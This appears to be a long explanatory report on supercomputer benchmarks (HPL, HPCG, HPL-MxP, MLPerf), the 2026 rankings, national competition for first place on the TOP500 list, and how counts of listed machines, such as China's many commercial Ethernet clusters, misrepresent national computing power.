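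Each nonzero entry needs one multiplication and one addition. The processor has to fetch the 8-byte entry and usually a 4-byte column number, which makes at least 6 bytes per operation. The matrix is far too large for the fast memory on the chip, so the processor must fetch everything again at the next step. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, so even with the best software it can reach only about 0.56 teraflop/s, less than 1 percent of its FP64 peak.

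The network matters in HPCG too, because processors have to exchange values for cells along the borders of their parts of the grid. They also have to add up contributions from the whole machine to calculate the size of each step, and all of them wait for the total. HPCG also has a preconditioner, which speeds up convergence by sweeping through the grid and solving coarser versions of the problem. During a sweep, cells depend on neighbours that the program has just updated, so it is harder to process many cells at once.

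Heroux said that HPL and HPCG "act as bookends on the performance spectrum", according to Sandia LabNews' *Benchmark developed by Mike Heroux gains adherents*. This is a weaker claim than saying that HPCG predicts how fast applications will run. Most programs reuse data more than HPCG does and less than HPL does, so the share of a machine's peak speed they reach should usually fall between the shares the two benchmarks reach.

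### HPL-MxP and low precision

HPCG uses 64-bit arithmetic throughout, so it is no better than HPL at measuring the low-precision speed that matters for AI. In Pilz and colleagues' figures, Eagle is 1.27 times as fast as Fugaku on HPL (5.6 × 10^17 against 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s), but its peak 8-bit speed is 6.7 times as high (2.9 × 10^19 against 4.3 × 10^18).

Part of the increase comes from comparing a timed run with a specification, as Eagle's FP64 peak is already 1.58 times Fugaku's. The rest comes from how much each machine's chips gain at lower precision. Going from 64 bits to 8 raises Fugaku's peak eightfold, because its processors can handle eight 8-bit whole numbers in the space of one 64-bit number (they have no FP8 format). The same change raises Eagle's peak about 34-fold, because its H100s have low-precision matrix circuits.

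HPL-MxP, formerly HPL-AI, measures some of this extra speed. Like HPL, it solves a dense system of equations, but it does most of the arithmetic in low precision and then corrects the answer. For example, suppose a crude calculator keeps only one digit, so it gives 1/3 as 0.3. Its first solution to 3x = 1 is x = 0.3. An accurate calculator shows that 3 × 0.3 falls short of 1 by 0.1. The crude calculator multiplies this shortfall by 0.3 to get a correction of 0.03, so x becomes 0.33. The shortfall is now 0.01, and the next correction gives 0.333. Each round adds a correct digit to x, even though the crude calculator still uses 0.3 for 1/3.

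Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, describe the same procedure for millions of equations:

1. The program splits A into triangular matrices L and U, mostly in 16-bit arithmetic, and uses them to find an approximate solution x.
2. It calculates the residual r = b − Ax in 64-bit arithmetic.
3. It uses the rough L and U to estimate a correction d, by solving LUd = r.
4. It adds d to x and returns to step 2 until the answer is as accurate as HPL's.

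This simple form of refinement can stall or diverge if the equations are very sensitive to small errors, so the benchmark's designers recommend a more robust method, GMRES (the generalised minimal residual method). GMRES stores the directions of its earlier corrections and finds the combination of them that leaves the smallest residual. L and U still bring each correction close to the right answer, so GMRES usually needs only a handful of iterations. Without them, it needed over 700 for some large matrices. A run that takes more than 50 iterations is invalid.

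The corrections add little computation. For 20 million equations, one round of refinement takes roughly 1.6 × 10^15 operations, so even 50 rounds would add less than one part in 60,000 to the arithmetic of the factorisation. To calculate the score, the program divides essentially the same operation count as HPL uses by the total time, including the corrections. An HPL-MxP score of 10 exaflop/s therefore means that the machine solved the equations as quickly as a machine running at 10 exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic would have.

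However, HPL-MxP's equations are easier to solve than HPL's. The program can factorise the matrices without partial pivoting, which reorders rows to limit rounding errors. HPL-AI's early *Rules* required each diagonal entry to equal the sum of the absolute values of the others in its row. Dongarra and Luszczek now advise against using a similar type of matrix in official runs, because the solution is so predictable that a program could skip much of the computation.

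In an online note, *HPL-MxP*, the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood makes the more basic objection that the benchmark mostly measures how fast the chips multiply low-precision matrices, because low-precision factorisation takes up almost the entire run on a large machine. Moving from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the score for the same equations and the same final accuracy. According to Lockwood, 8-bit (FP8) results began to appear around November 2025 and disrupted the ranking, and the organisers then set a minimum of 16 bits. The June 2026 table still lists two scores for the Japanese machine ABCI 3.0, 2.37 and 1.22 exaflop/s, without explanation. Their ratio of almost two is what one would expect from an 8-bit and a 16-bit run.

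It is also unclear how much scientific software can use the extra speed. The Next Platform doubts that many real applications use mixed-precision solvers. *Scaling the memory wall using mixed-precision* (Kashi, Koukpaizan and colleagues, 2025) works with a newer benchmark, HPG-MxP, which applies mixed precision to sparse equations. The gains there should be smaller than in HPL-MxP. A 16-bit number takes up a quarter of the space of a 64-bit one, so a program that spends its time waiting for memory can't run much more than four times as fast.

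MLPerf, which began in 2018, tests AI directly. Its training tests time how long a neural network takes to reach a set level of quality, such as a given accuracy at recognising images. Low-precision arithmetic therefore helps only if the network still reaches that level. Other MLPerf tests measure how quickly a trained model answers requests. The results are more relevant to AI than any LINPACK score, but they depend heavily on software. Submitters also choose how many chips to use, so a result may cover only a small part of a cluster and give no indication of its full size. The organisers replace the models as AI changes, which makes it hard to follow progress over decades.

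### How the order changes in 2026

The scores below come from the June 2026 lists in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) and its summary of the other benchmarks. ServerNews reported that the ten fastest machines on HPL were the same in November, and Xinhua reported that LineShine kept its HPCG lead with the same score. Speeds are in petaflop/s, with each machine's place in the full ranking in brackets.

| Machine | HPL | HPCG | HPCG as share of HPL | HPL-MxP | HPL-MxP divided by HPL |
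|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 (1) | 22.00 (1) | 1.0% | 7,920 (4) | 3.6 |
| El Capitan | 1,809 (2) | 17.41 (2) | 1.0% | 16,700 (1) | 9.2 |
| Frontier | 1,353 (3) | 14.05 (4) | 1.0% | 11,400 (3) | 8.4 |
| Aurora | 1,012 (4) | 5.61 (6) | 0.6% | 11,600 (2) | 11.5 |
| Fugaku | 442 (9) | 16.00 (3) | 3.6% | 2,000 (10) | 4.5 |

Fugaku's position changes the most between benchmarks. El Capitan is about four times as fast as Fugaku on HPL and eight times as fast on HPL-MxP, but only 9 percent faster on HPCG. Fugaku's processors can read about 0.3 bytes from memory for every operation they can do at peak speed, compared with 0.05 for an H100. This higher ratio kept Fugaku first on HPCG from June 2020 until El Capitan overtook it in 2025. Frontier never passed Fugaku on HPCG, although it is three times as fast on HPL.

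For LineShine, El Capitan and Frontier, HPCG adds little to what HPL shows. All three reach about 1 percent of their HPL speed on HPCG, so both benchmarks rank them in the same order. Aurora's lower share is misleading because its HPCG score dates from 2024, when Intel announced that the run had used only 39 percent of the machine. If performance scaled proportionally, the whole machine would reach about 14 petaflop/s, close to Frontier's score.

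On HPL-MxP, LineShine, which has no separate AI accelerators, drops to fourth, with less than half of El Capitan's score. It beats Germany's JUPITER Booster by less than 0.01%, although LineShine is more than twice as fast on HPL.

SoftBank's CHIE-4, a Japanese machine built from Nvidia B200s, ranks 21st on HPL but seventh on HPL-MxP, where it runs 24.4 times as fast. A large multiple can reflect slow 64-bit arithmetic as well as fast low-precision arithmetic, and here it probably reflects both. Dongarra and Luszczek note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, are slower at 64-bit arithmetic than the previous generation. If manufacturers keep sacrificing 64-bit speed for low-precision speed, HPL scores will become less and less informative about new AI machines.

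### Why HPL is still the standard

The main weakness of the alternative rankings is low participation. The HPCG list had 15 entries in June 2014 and more than 60 by November 2015. Growth then slowed sharply, and in November 2025 the list had 129 machines, just over a quarter as many as the TOP500 (HPCG, 2025).

Some of the largest machines are missing from the HPCG ranking. Germany's JUPITER Booster, fifth on HPL, has no HPCG result. Italy's HPC6 uses the same chips as Finland's LUMI and is larger, yet LUMI ranks seventh and HPC6 is not in the top ten, so its owner, the energy company Eni, has almost certainly not submitted a score. An HPCG total for Germany or Italy would therefore leave out much of the country's computing power.

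According to Pilz and colleagues, neither HPL-MxP nor MLPerf has been widely adopted. Eagle, for example, is missing from the HPL-MxP top ten, though its H100s should easily have earned it a place. The companies that own the biggest AI clusters have little reason to interrupt paying work to run a benchmark, and this affects these rankings as much as it affects the TOP500.

Publicity probably also counts against HPCG. An owner who has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a machine would rather announce that it has passed an exaflop/s than that it runs at 1 percent of that speed. HPL is also convenient, because manufacturers have tuned it for decades and many centres already run it to check new hardware, so submitting the result takes little extra effort.

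Only some creators of alternatives wanted to replace the LINPACK ranking. Kramer did, and Dice Insights' *alternative to top500 list in the works* (2013) suggested that an agreed alternative might make the TOP500 less important. But Dongarra and Heroux presented HPCG as a companion to HPL, and the TOP500 now publishes HPCG and Green500 results beside its own. Switching the main ranking to HPCG would break a series that goes back to 1993, because nobody can run the new test on machines scrapped decades ago.

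## Why have countries competed for the world's fastest supercomputer?

Most of the machines that have led the TOP500 had a practical purpose, such as maintaining nuclear weapons without test explosions or modelling the climate. Prestige has mattered more in arguments over whether to pay for them. Only three countries have held first place. The United States has led 38 of the 68 lists, Japan 17 and China 13.

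The table gives each machine's score on the list where it took the lead. Most figures come from TOP500's history of its leaders and from *Fastest supercomputer by year*.

| Lists led | Machine | Country | Rmax on taking the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 1993 | CM-5 | United States | 59.7 gigaflop/s |
| Nov 1993 | Numerical Wind Tunnel | Japan | 124.2 gigaflop/s |
| Jun 1994 | Paragon XP/S 140 | United States | 143.4 gigaflop/s |
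| Nov 1994 – Nov 1995 | Numerical Wind Tunnel | Japan | 170.0 gigaflop/s |
| Jun 1996 | SR2201 | Japan | 232.4 gigaflop/s |
| Nov 1996 | CP-PACS | Japan | 368.2 gigaflop/s |
| Jun 1997 – Jun 2000 | ASCI Red | United States | 1.07 teraflop/s |
| Nov 2000 – Nov 2001 | ASCI White | United States | 4.94 teraflop/s |
| Jun 2002 – Jun 2004 | Earth Simulator | Japan | 35.9 teraflop/s |
| Nov 2004 – Nov 2007 | BlueGene/L | United States | 70.7 teraflop/s |
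| Jun 2008 – Jun 2009 | Roadrunner | United States | 1.03 petaflop/s |
| Nov 2009 – Jun 2010 | Jaguar | United States | 1.76 petaflop/s |
| Nov 2010 | Tianhe-1A | China | 2.57 petaflop/s |
| Jun 2011 – Nov 2011 | K computer | Japan | 8.16 petaflop/s |
| Jun 2012 | Sequoia | United States | 16.3 petaflop/s |
| Nov 2012 | Titan | United States | 17.6 petaflop/s |
| Jun 2013 – Nov 2015 | Tianhe-2 | China | 33.9 petaflop/s |
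| Jun 2016 – Nov 2017 | Sunway TaihuLight | China | 93.0 petaflop/s |
| Jun 2018 – Nov 2019 | Summit | United States | 122.3 petaflop/s |
| Jun 2020 – Nov 2021 | Fugaku | Japan | 415 petaflop/s |
| Jun 2022 – Jun 2024 | Frontier | United States | 1.10 exaflop/s |
| Nov 2024 – Nov 2025 | El Capitan | United States | 1.74 exaflop/s |
| Jun 2026 – Nov 2026 | LineShine | China | 2.20 exaflop/s |

Several machines became faster while they ranked first. BlueGene/L, for instance, went from 70.7 to 478.2 teraflop/s in three years. The SR2201's score is uncertain, because TOP500's June 1997 list gives it as 220.4 gigaflop/s.

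### Aircraft, physics and nuclear weapons in the 1990s

Japan and the United States traded the lead on the early TOP500 lists. Fujitsu and Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory developed the Numerical Wind Tunnel to simulate airflow around aircraft. The University of Tsukuba wanted CP-PACS for computational physics. Planning began in the summer of 1991, and the education ministry approved the machine in the spring of 1992, more than a year before the first list came out, so its designers were not aiming for a place on it.

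The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, trace the early decades of American supercomputing to federal money for codebreaking and nuclear weapons. After the last American nuclear test in 1992, the Department of Energy set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to give the weapons laboratories computers for simulating ageing warheads. The programme's first machine, ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories, took first place on the TOP500 list in June 1997 with 1.07 teraflop/s. The next three machines were all Japanese, and ASCI Red was nearly three times as fast as the fastest of them, CP-PACS. TOP500's history describes ASCI as a completely new source of funds and the foundation of American dominance.

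The locations of the top-ranked American machines support this account. Machines at the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore) led 26 of the 38 lists that the United States has topped. Machines at Oak Ridge, a Department of Energy science laboratory, led the other 12, starting with Jaguar in November 2009. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (2014) wrote that the department had driven the state of the art primarily for weapons development and then for looking after the stockpile. The laboratories would have needed fast machines for this work even if no other country had been building them.

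### The Earth Simulator and the alarm in Washington

In June 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator, in Yokohama, scored 35.86 teraflop/s, almost five times as much as ASCI White, the American machine it displaced. NEC had built it for the Japanese government to study climate, weather and earthquakes. It cost at least $350 million, according to the briefing paper in *Supercomputing* (2003), the record of a House Committee on Science hearing. Dongarra calculated in *It's a Sign, Not a Race* (2002) that it was faster than the next twelve machines combined. It was also faster than all of the Department of Energy's listed computers combined, which totaled 27.5 teraflop/s.

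The designers chose vector processors for a practical reason. A standard climate model ran at about 30 percent of peak speed on existing vector machines, but at only 1 to 7 percent on machines made from ordinary microprocessors.

LINPACK probably understated the Earth Simulator's lead over ASCI White. The committee's briefing paper estimated that typical scientific programs could use 30 to 50 percent of the Earth Simulator's peak speed, but only 5 to 10 percent of an American machine's. On those figures, the Earth Simulator would have run such programs between 11 and 37 times as fast as ASCI White.

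Dongarra called the American reaction "Computenik", after the Soviet satellite Sputnik, according to Washington Technology's *Return of the supercomputers* (2004). The Department of Energy's *Reasserting U.S. Leadership in Scientific Computation* said that the country had lost the lead in climate science and that other fields were at risk. At a conference in late 2002, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced two contracts with IBM for supercomputers at Livermore. Route Fifty's *High-end system buys boost labs* (2003) began its report with "The feds don't like coming in second."

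At a House Committee on Science hearing in July 2003, chairman Sherwood Boehlert said there was no crisis, since Americans still made and used most of the world's supercomputers, but he also told the witnesses, "I don't want to be second to anybody". A week earlier, a House subcommittee had set the Department of Energy's budget for scientific computing research at $213.5 million, $40 million more than the department had asked for. The Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act, which became law in November 2004, directed the department to run leading machines that outside researchers could apply to use.

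That same month, IBM's BlueGene/L took first place back for the United States. It was still a test system at IBM's plant in Rochester, Minnesota, and Kramer later objected to this kind of early entry. After completion it moved to Livermore, a weapons laboratory, so it did little for the climate scientists whose lost lead had worried the department. Those scientists had more to gain from the 2004 law and from the open facility at Oak Ridge, where Jaguar later ran.

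### Tianhe-1A and a second Sputnik

China first led the list in November 2010, when Tianhe-1A, in Tianjin, scored 2.57 petaflop/s, 46 percent more than Jaguar. The National University of Defense Technology, a military university, designed Tianhe-1A, which researchers used for problems such as petroleum exploration.

In a speech that month, the American energy secretary, Steven Chu, described China's technological progress as a "Sputnik moment" for the United States. Most of the speech concerned clean energy, and the supercomputer was one example alongside wind turbines and solar panels. In its summary, the Department of Energy claimed that the United States still had unrivalled expertise in using supercomputers, but insisted that it had to keep making them faster. If American expertise was still unrivalled, losing first place had not yet done American science much harm.

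*Dona Crawford addresses China's rise as supercomputing power* (Johnston, 2011) reports on a public talk that Livermore's head of computing gave when Chinese machines ranked first and third. It describes the question of who dominated the field as more complicated than the ranking.

### Japan's argument over second place

Japan's K computer displaced Tianhe-1A as the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2011 with 8.16 petaflop/s, and reached 10.51 by November. The Japanese government had almost stopped the project two years earlier. The research institute RIKEN had been developing the machine since 2006, and NEC and Hitachi had pulled out, leaving Fujitsu as the only contractor. In November 2009 a government panel looking for wasteful spending recommended cutting nearly all of the project's budget for the next year, about 27 billion yen ($300 million).

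International Business Times' *Japan's freeze on supercomputers marks end of era* reports that one panel member asked, "Does Japan need to be No.1 in this?" The supercomputer project had already cost 54.5 billion yen and was likely to need another 70 billion, about $1.4 billion in total at the exchange rate then. Kazinform's *Japan's new supercomputer ranked fastest in world* (2020) reports that the lawmaker Renho, also on the panel, questioned whether the country should pursue first place during an economic crisis.

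Four Nobel laureates joined a public protest. AFP's *Japan scientists attack govt research cut plans* (2009) quotes the physicist Toshihide Maskawa's answer to the panel: "If you're satisfied with second place, you can end up in 30th place". The chemist Ryoji Noyori accused the panel of judging science purely by its cost.

Maskawa's answer is a reason to be ambitious in research, but it doesn't explain why a country should own the fastest computer. Biologists or engineers using the second-fastest machine can still be the first to make a discovery. The panel's own complaint, narrower than the famous question, was that the benefits were hard for taxpayers to see. Yukio Edano, who chaired the budget sessions, said the decision would have been different if the science ministry had properly explained what the computer could achieve.

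The scientists still won funding in December, when ministers agreed to provide 23 billion yen, according to HPCwire's *Japan Looks to Reinstate Supercomputer Funding* (2009). The project's stated aims were both to support biotechnology and nanotechnology and to keep Japan at the forefront of supercomputing.

### China's long lead and the American exascale programme

After two American machines briefly held first place, China led ten lists in a row. Tianhe-2, also from the National University of Defense Technology, took the lead in June 2013 with 33.86 petaflop/s, nearly twice the score of Oak Ridge's Titan. The university said it would use the machine for simulation, analysis and "government security applications". Tianhe-2 contained 80,000 Intel processors, and the United States later blocked the supply of chips for its planned upgrade.

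Sunway TaihuLight, in Wuxi, followed in June 2016 with 93 petaflop/s. Its announced uses included climate modelling, life sciences and manufacturing. Its processors were designed in China, so building it also supported the domestic chip industry in a way that Tianhe-2 had not. A country that expects to lose access to foreign chips has reason to build a large machine from its own, even if they are harder to program, because the order pays for the design work and gives engineers a demanding customer.

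The next target was an exaflop/s. The Exascale Report (2013), a trade newsletter, said that in 2010 most people in the field had expected countries to work towards it together, but that by July 2013 China had the political will to spend whatever was needed to "own this space". In July 2015 President Obama ordered a National Strategic Computing Initiative, which called for faster development of an exascale machine. According to insideHPC's *US At Risk of Falling Behind in Supercomputing* (2016), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warned that year that falling behind China, Japan or Europe would harm the American economy and national security.

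By then the Department of Energy had ordered two supercomputers in response to Tianhe-2. eWeek's *U.S. Risks Losing Edge in HPC, Supercomputing, Report Says* reports that in 2014 it chose IBM and Nvidia to build Summit for Oak Ridge and Sierra for Livermore. Summit took first place in June 2018 with 122.3 petaflop/s. Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, became the first listed exascale machine in June 2022, and El Capitan followed at Livermore in November 2024. A remeasurement a year later raised El Capitan's score from 1.742 to 1.809 exaflop/s.

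The programme built Summit and Frontier for science and El Capitan for nuclear weapons work. Both groups of users had work that needed faster computers, but neither needed exactly one exaflop/s (10^18 operations per second) on LINPACK, because nothing in physics or climate science suddenly becomes possible at that speed. The figure was useful mainly as a target that engineers and politicians could both remember.

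### Fugaku and JUPITER

Fugaku, which RIKEN and Fujitsu developed as the successor to the K computer, took first place from Summit in June 2020. According to RIKEN, its planners had set a different kind of target, which was to make it 100 times as powerful as the K computer in actual applications, and nine research institutes took part in its design. This was close to the explanation that Edano had said in 2009 was missing.

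Prestige still mattered, however. When Fugaku led four rankings at once (HPL, HPCG, HPL-AI and Graph500), the director of RIKEN's computing centre, Satoshi Matsuoka, said this showed it was the world's highest-performing supercomputer. After Frontier overtook it on HPL in 2022, RIKEN pointed out that Fugaku still led on HPCG and Graph500, as Kazinform's *Japan's Fugaku loses title as world's fastest supercomputer* reports.

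Japan's budget for Fugaku was about $1 billion over six years, compared with $600 million for each of the biggest American systems then planned (Clark, 2020, *Japanese Supercomputer Is Crowned World's Speediest*). The $1 billion also covered the development of technology, so the comparison is unfair to Japan. Part of the money was industrial policy, since Fujitsu designed a new processor for Fugaku under licence from Arm, whose designs are in most smartphones.

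Europe has never led the list, but in November 2025 its most powerful machine, JUPITER, became the first exascale system outside the United States. It is at Jülich in Germany and belongs to EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* describes it as a flagship for science and industry. The French company Eviden supplied the system, though it uses Nvidia processors.

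TOP500 lists JUPITER's score as 1,000.00 petaflop/s, or one exaflop/s, the threshold for exascale. A timed run is very unlikely to land on such a round number by chance. Perhaps somebody rounded the result, or the team stopped tuning once the machine had passed the threshold. A score of 995 petaflop/s would have made no difference to a scientist using the machine, but it would have kept Europe out of the exascale group. JUPITER ranked fourth at the time and has ranked fifth since LineShine joined the list.

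### Does the contest distort spending?

A month after Tianhe-1A took first place, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology warned in *Designing a Digital Future* that a "single-minded focus" on leading in FLOP/s was probably not in the national interest. The council argued that LINPACK measured only one of the capabilities the country needed, and that an arms race could be expensive and take money from basic research that might produce better machines later.

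The advisers also had technical reasons to question a single race, which makes less sense when different users need different machines. insideHPC's *PCAST Report* (2010) quotes their view that the tasks for large computers had been "splintering" and that the bottlenecks had moved because some components had improved faster than others. Gropp (2011) notes in *High-performance computing in the PCAST Report* that the council's report also urged broad and sustained support for computing research, so the council was not trying to save money.

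Countries racing to build the fastest supercomputer can easily neglect software, since a new program doesn't earn a place on the TOP500 list. Dongarra told the Department of Energy's advisers in 2002 that the department's main scientific software programme, SciDAC, received about $60 million a year, although the original plan had called for $250 million. He also asked whether the department had simply relabelled SciDAC as its response to the Earth Simulator. He wanted a ten-year plan covering several generations of machines, and complained about five-year projects that changed focus every year.

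Chasing a high LINPACK score can also lead to a badly balanced machine, as Kramer argued when he kept Blue Waters off the list. The danger is probably greater for centres with modest budgets, which have to choose between fast memory and a high rank. The Earth Simulator and Fugaku both began with the needs of scientific programs and still reached first place, but their budgets were large enough to pay for both.

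Supporters of the race reply that rankings get useful machines funded when expert advice does not. Dongarra's talk offers good evidence for this, though its title rejects the idea of a race. A presidential advisory committee had recommended a plan for reaching a petaflop/s in scientific computing by 2010, but two and a half years later no agency had taken it up. Congress began to act only after the Earth Simulator appeared.

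Boehlert's own career suggests why. He told the 2003 hearing that as a new congressman in 1983 he had heard the Nobel laureate physicist Kenneth Wilson testify that ordinary graduate students in Britain, Japan and Germany had better access to advanced computers than Wilson himself did. Boehlert admitted that he hadn't understood the technology then and wasn't sure he did now, but the comparison with other countries made him a champion of the national supercomputer centres, which opened from 1985 and served thousands of academic users. Wilson was comparing access, however, and a legislator who responds only to losing first place may buy one very fast machine and leave most scientists waiting. At the time of the hearing, funding for the academic centres was uncertain beyond 2004.

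### Do listed machines improve research?

The National Academies' *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) concluded that the returns on further investment in supercomputing would greatly exceed the cost, but conceded that the benefits were hard to quantify. A few researchers have since tried to measure them for universities.

In *High Performance Computing Instrumentation and Research Productivity in U.S. Universities*, Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2010) used TOP500 entries as a sign of investment in computing. They compared about 200 research universities by new National Science Foundation funding and growth in published articles. Investment was a good predictor of both, according to the University of Arkansas' *Supercomputers Increase Research Competitiveness*. This doesn't show that the computers caused the success, because a university with plenty of grants can more easily afford a supercomputer, and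 a strong physics department is more likely to ask for one.

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities* (Apon and Ngo, 2014), compared departments in individual fields at universities with and without a large computer of their own. It estimated each department's technical efficiency, which is how much it produces from its resources compared with the best performers. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) reports that chemistry departments with access to a TOP500 machine were twice as efficient as those without. The advantage was 35 percent in civil engineering and smaller in physics. There was no benefit in computer science, economics or English, and the results for biology were mixed.

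The pattern is mostly plausible, since chemists run large simulations and English scholars rarely do. The odd result is history, which the paper's abstract lists among the fields that gained, though HPCwire lists evolutionary biology in its place. If history departments really did better at universities with supercomputers, the computers are unlikely to be the reason, and the method may be measuring some other advantage of those universities. That advantage could also explain part of the gain in chemistry.

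In *Powering Innovation*, Wang, Quang Huynh and Tang (2026) partly address this problem with a difference-in-differences study. It compares the change at universities that gain access to a computing platform with the change over the same period at universities that don't, which cancels out any lasting advantage, such as a rich endowment. They found that access had a significant effect on universities' efficiency at innovation. The method doesn't fully solve the problem, because a university that was already improving might still be more likely to get a platform.

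All three studies compare universities that have large computers with universities that don't. A machine ranked 400th on the TOP500 list counts the same as one ranked first, so the results may justify buying a supercomputer, but they can't show that the fastest one is worth the extra money.

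## What does the number of listed machines say about a country?

A count of TOP500 entries, like the university studies, ignores differences in speed. Most machines on the list are not much faster than the slowest one, so a country's count depends mainly on how many mid-sized clusters its companies choose to enter. China's count rose from 37 in mid-2015 to 227 in November 2018, then fell to 18 by November 2026. Neither the rise nor the fall is a good measure of how the country's computing power changed.

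### China's rise and fall

The table shows how many entries each country had, as TOP500 or the press reported at the time.

| List | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Jun 2015 | 37 | 231 |
| Nov 2015 | 109 | 200 |
| Jun 2016 | 167 | 165 |
| Nov 2016 | 171 | 171 |
| Jun 2017 | 160 | 169 |
| Nov 2017 | 202 | 143 |
| Jun 2018 | 206 | 124 |
| Nov 2018 | 227 | 109 |
| Jun 2019 | 219 | 116 |
| Nov 2019 | 227 | 118 |
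| Nov 2021 | 173 | 149 |
| Nov 2024 | 63 | 171 |
| Jun 2025 | 46 | 173 |
| Nov 2026 | 18 | 163 |

Published counts for the same list sometimes differ by one. The TOP500 (2019) press release gives China 227 entries and the United States 118, but the percentages in TOP500's highlights of that list work out to 228 and 117.

The count was volatile even before the rise. China had 61 entries in November 2014 and lost 24 of them in the next few months as older machines near the bottom dropped out (The Next Platform, 2015), while its Tianhe-2 stayed in first place.

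China first overtook the United States in June 2016, by two machines. The countries were tied that November (CDRinfo, 2016), and the United States was ahead again in June 2017. China took a clear lead only in November 2017.

### How ordinary servers got onto the list

Three Chinese computer makers, Lenovo, Inspur and Sugon, account for much of the growth. According to eWeek's *China Makes Its Move in Supercomputers*, Lenovo went from 3 entries to 25 between the two lists of 2015, partly because it had taken over IBM's standard server business, and Sugon reached 49. Inspur went from 20 to 56 in the six months to November 2017, according to China Daily (2017).

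*Lenovo Data Center Group largest provider of TOP500 supercomputers* (Young, 2018) quotes Lenovo as saying that it had set a goal in 2017 of becoming the list's largest supplier by 2020. It reached that goal two years early, with 117 systems. A company that measures its success by the number of entries has good reason to enter many small machines.

An internet, telecom or cloud company would buy thousands of servers for its normal business and link them with Ethernet, the standard network of offices and data centres. Someone would then run the HPL benchmark on a batch of these servers and submit the batch to the TOP500 as a supercomputer, usually without naming the company that had bought them.

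*Top500 November 2018 Our New Systems Analysis and What Must Stop* (2018), by the server hardware review site ServeTheHome, describes how common this had become. It found that 110 of the 153 new systems on that list used Ethernet. Of Lenovo's 69 new entries, 52 seemed to belong to hosting services and similar businesses. One Sugon cluster listed as new, at a Chinese internet company, had five-year-old processors. ServeTheHome's explanation was that Sugon was getting customers to run LINPACK on clusters they already had.

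Running a large problem helped to offset the slow network. TOP500's *ZZ6* describes a Lenovo cluster on 10-gigabit Ethernet that solved 4.3 million equations at 2.65 petaflop/s. Based on HPL's operation count, the run must have taken about five and a half hours, an hour longer than LineShine's, although LineShine is about 800 times as fast. Even so, the Lenovo cluster reached only 48 percent of its peak speed, which would be poor for a scientific machine but was enough for a place on the list.

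### Which entries give the practice away

The site name, interconnect and score in the list are useful for spotting these clusters. In the November 2019 list (TOP500, 2019), five of the top hundred machines were Lenovo clusters at a site in China called "Service Provider T". All five used the same 20-core processor and 25-gigabit Ethernet.

| Rank | Cores | Rmax (petaflop/s) | Servers, at two processors each |
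|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 76,000 | 3.09 | 1,900 |
| 81 | 73,600 | 2.99 | 1,840 |
| 83 | 72,000 | 2.93 | 1,800 |
| 91 | 68,000 | 2.78 | 1,700 |
| 98 | 64,000 | 2.62 | 1,600 |

All five machines scored about 41 gigaflop/s per core and had suspiciously round server counts, so they look like batches from one large purchase. Together they had 8,840 servers and scored 14.41 petaflop/s. As a single machine they would have ranked about 13th, if the network could have handled a run that size. Split into machines just above the list's minimum of 1.14 petaflop/s, they could have filled twelve places. The same hardware could therefore have added anywhere from one to twelve machines to China's count.

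Some entries are identical. TOP500's *Telecom Operator (C)* lists four Inspur clusters in Beijing, each with 47,320 cores and a score of 2,282,000 gigaflop/s. Four separate timed runs would almost never match this closely, so someone probably tested one cluster and used its score for all four.

Repeated scores alone don't prove much, however. The November 2019 list also has identical pairs of machines at the Japan Meteorological Agency, the UK Met Office and the European weather centre ECMWF, and weather services have good reason to own a second machine so that they can keep forecasting if one fails. Facebook and Nvidia each had a cluster with 60,512 cores, a score of 3.31 petaflop/s and a power draw of 350 kilowatts, so American companies evidently shared a result too.

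The network is a better clue to a machine's purpose, because scientific machines more often use InfiniBand or a custom network, which have shorter delays than ordinary Ethernet. ServeTheHome's *Top500 November 2019 Our New Systems Analysis* (2019) noted that Lenovo put many new clusters on 10-gigabit Ethernet, but not the ones it built specifically for research, such as Harvard's Cannon. An anonymous owner, slow Ethernet and a run of near-identical entries together strongly suggest that the machine was built for something other than science.

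American manufacturers had done much the same years earlier, though on a much smaller scale than the Chinese makers. TOP500's June 2011 list includes Hewlett-Packard clusters connected by Ethernet for an American "Social NW Provider" and a "Web Content Provider", and three identical IBM machines for a classified British customer. The November 2011 list includes two identical IBM clusters, also connected by Ethernet, for a "Network Company" in China.

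### One list, three answers

By November 2019, the number of listed machines and the other measures of national strength gave very different results. The entries and the shares of total Rmax come from the press release, and the last three rows follow from those figures and the list itself.

| Measure, November 2019 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 227 (45%) | 118 (24%) |
| Share of total Rmax | 31.9% | 37.8% |
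| Machines in the top 50 | 3 | 20 |
| Machines in the top 100 | 9 | 38 |
| Average Rmax (petaflop/s) | 2.3 | 5.3 |

China had nearly twice as many entries as the United States, but fewer machines in the top 50 than Japan, Germany or France. Of its 227 machines, 218 ranked below 100th, where they filled more than half of the 400 places. The fastest "Service Provider T" cluster reached 3.09 petaflop/s, below the 4.29 needed for the top 50, so a count of top-50 machines excludes all of these clusters.

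Share of Rmax falls between the other two measures because it includes the small machines but gives them little weight. However, a few very large machines can determine the result. Summit and Sierra, both at American national laboratories, supplied 243 of the roughly 624 petaflop/s in the American total, and TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A supplied 154 of China's 526. Without these four machines, the countries would have been almost level, at about 380 petaflop/s for the United States and 372 for China.

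China's other 225 machines averaged about 1.65 petaflop/s, not far above the minimum for the list. A country with so many machines near the bottom can gain or lose dozens of entries without much change in its total computing power.

Manufacturers' shares of systems and performance also differ. In June 2018, Lenovo had 23 percent of the systems and 12 percent of the performance, while Sugon had 11 percent and 4 percent (Strohmaier, 2018, *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List*). IBM had only 4 percent of the systems but 20 percent of the performance, largely because of Summit and Sierra.

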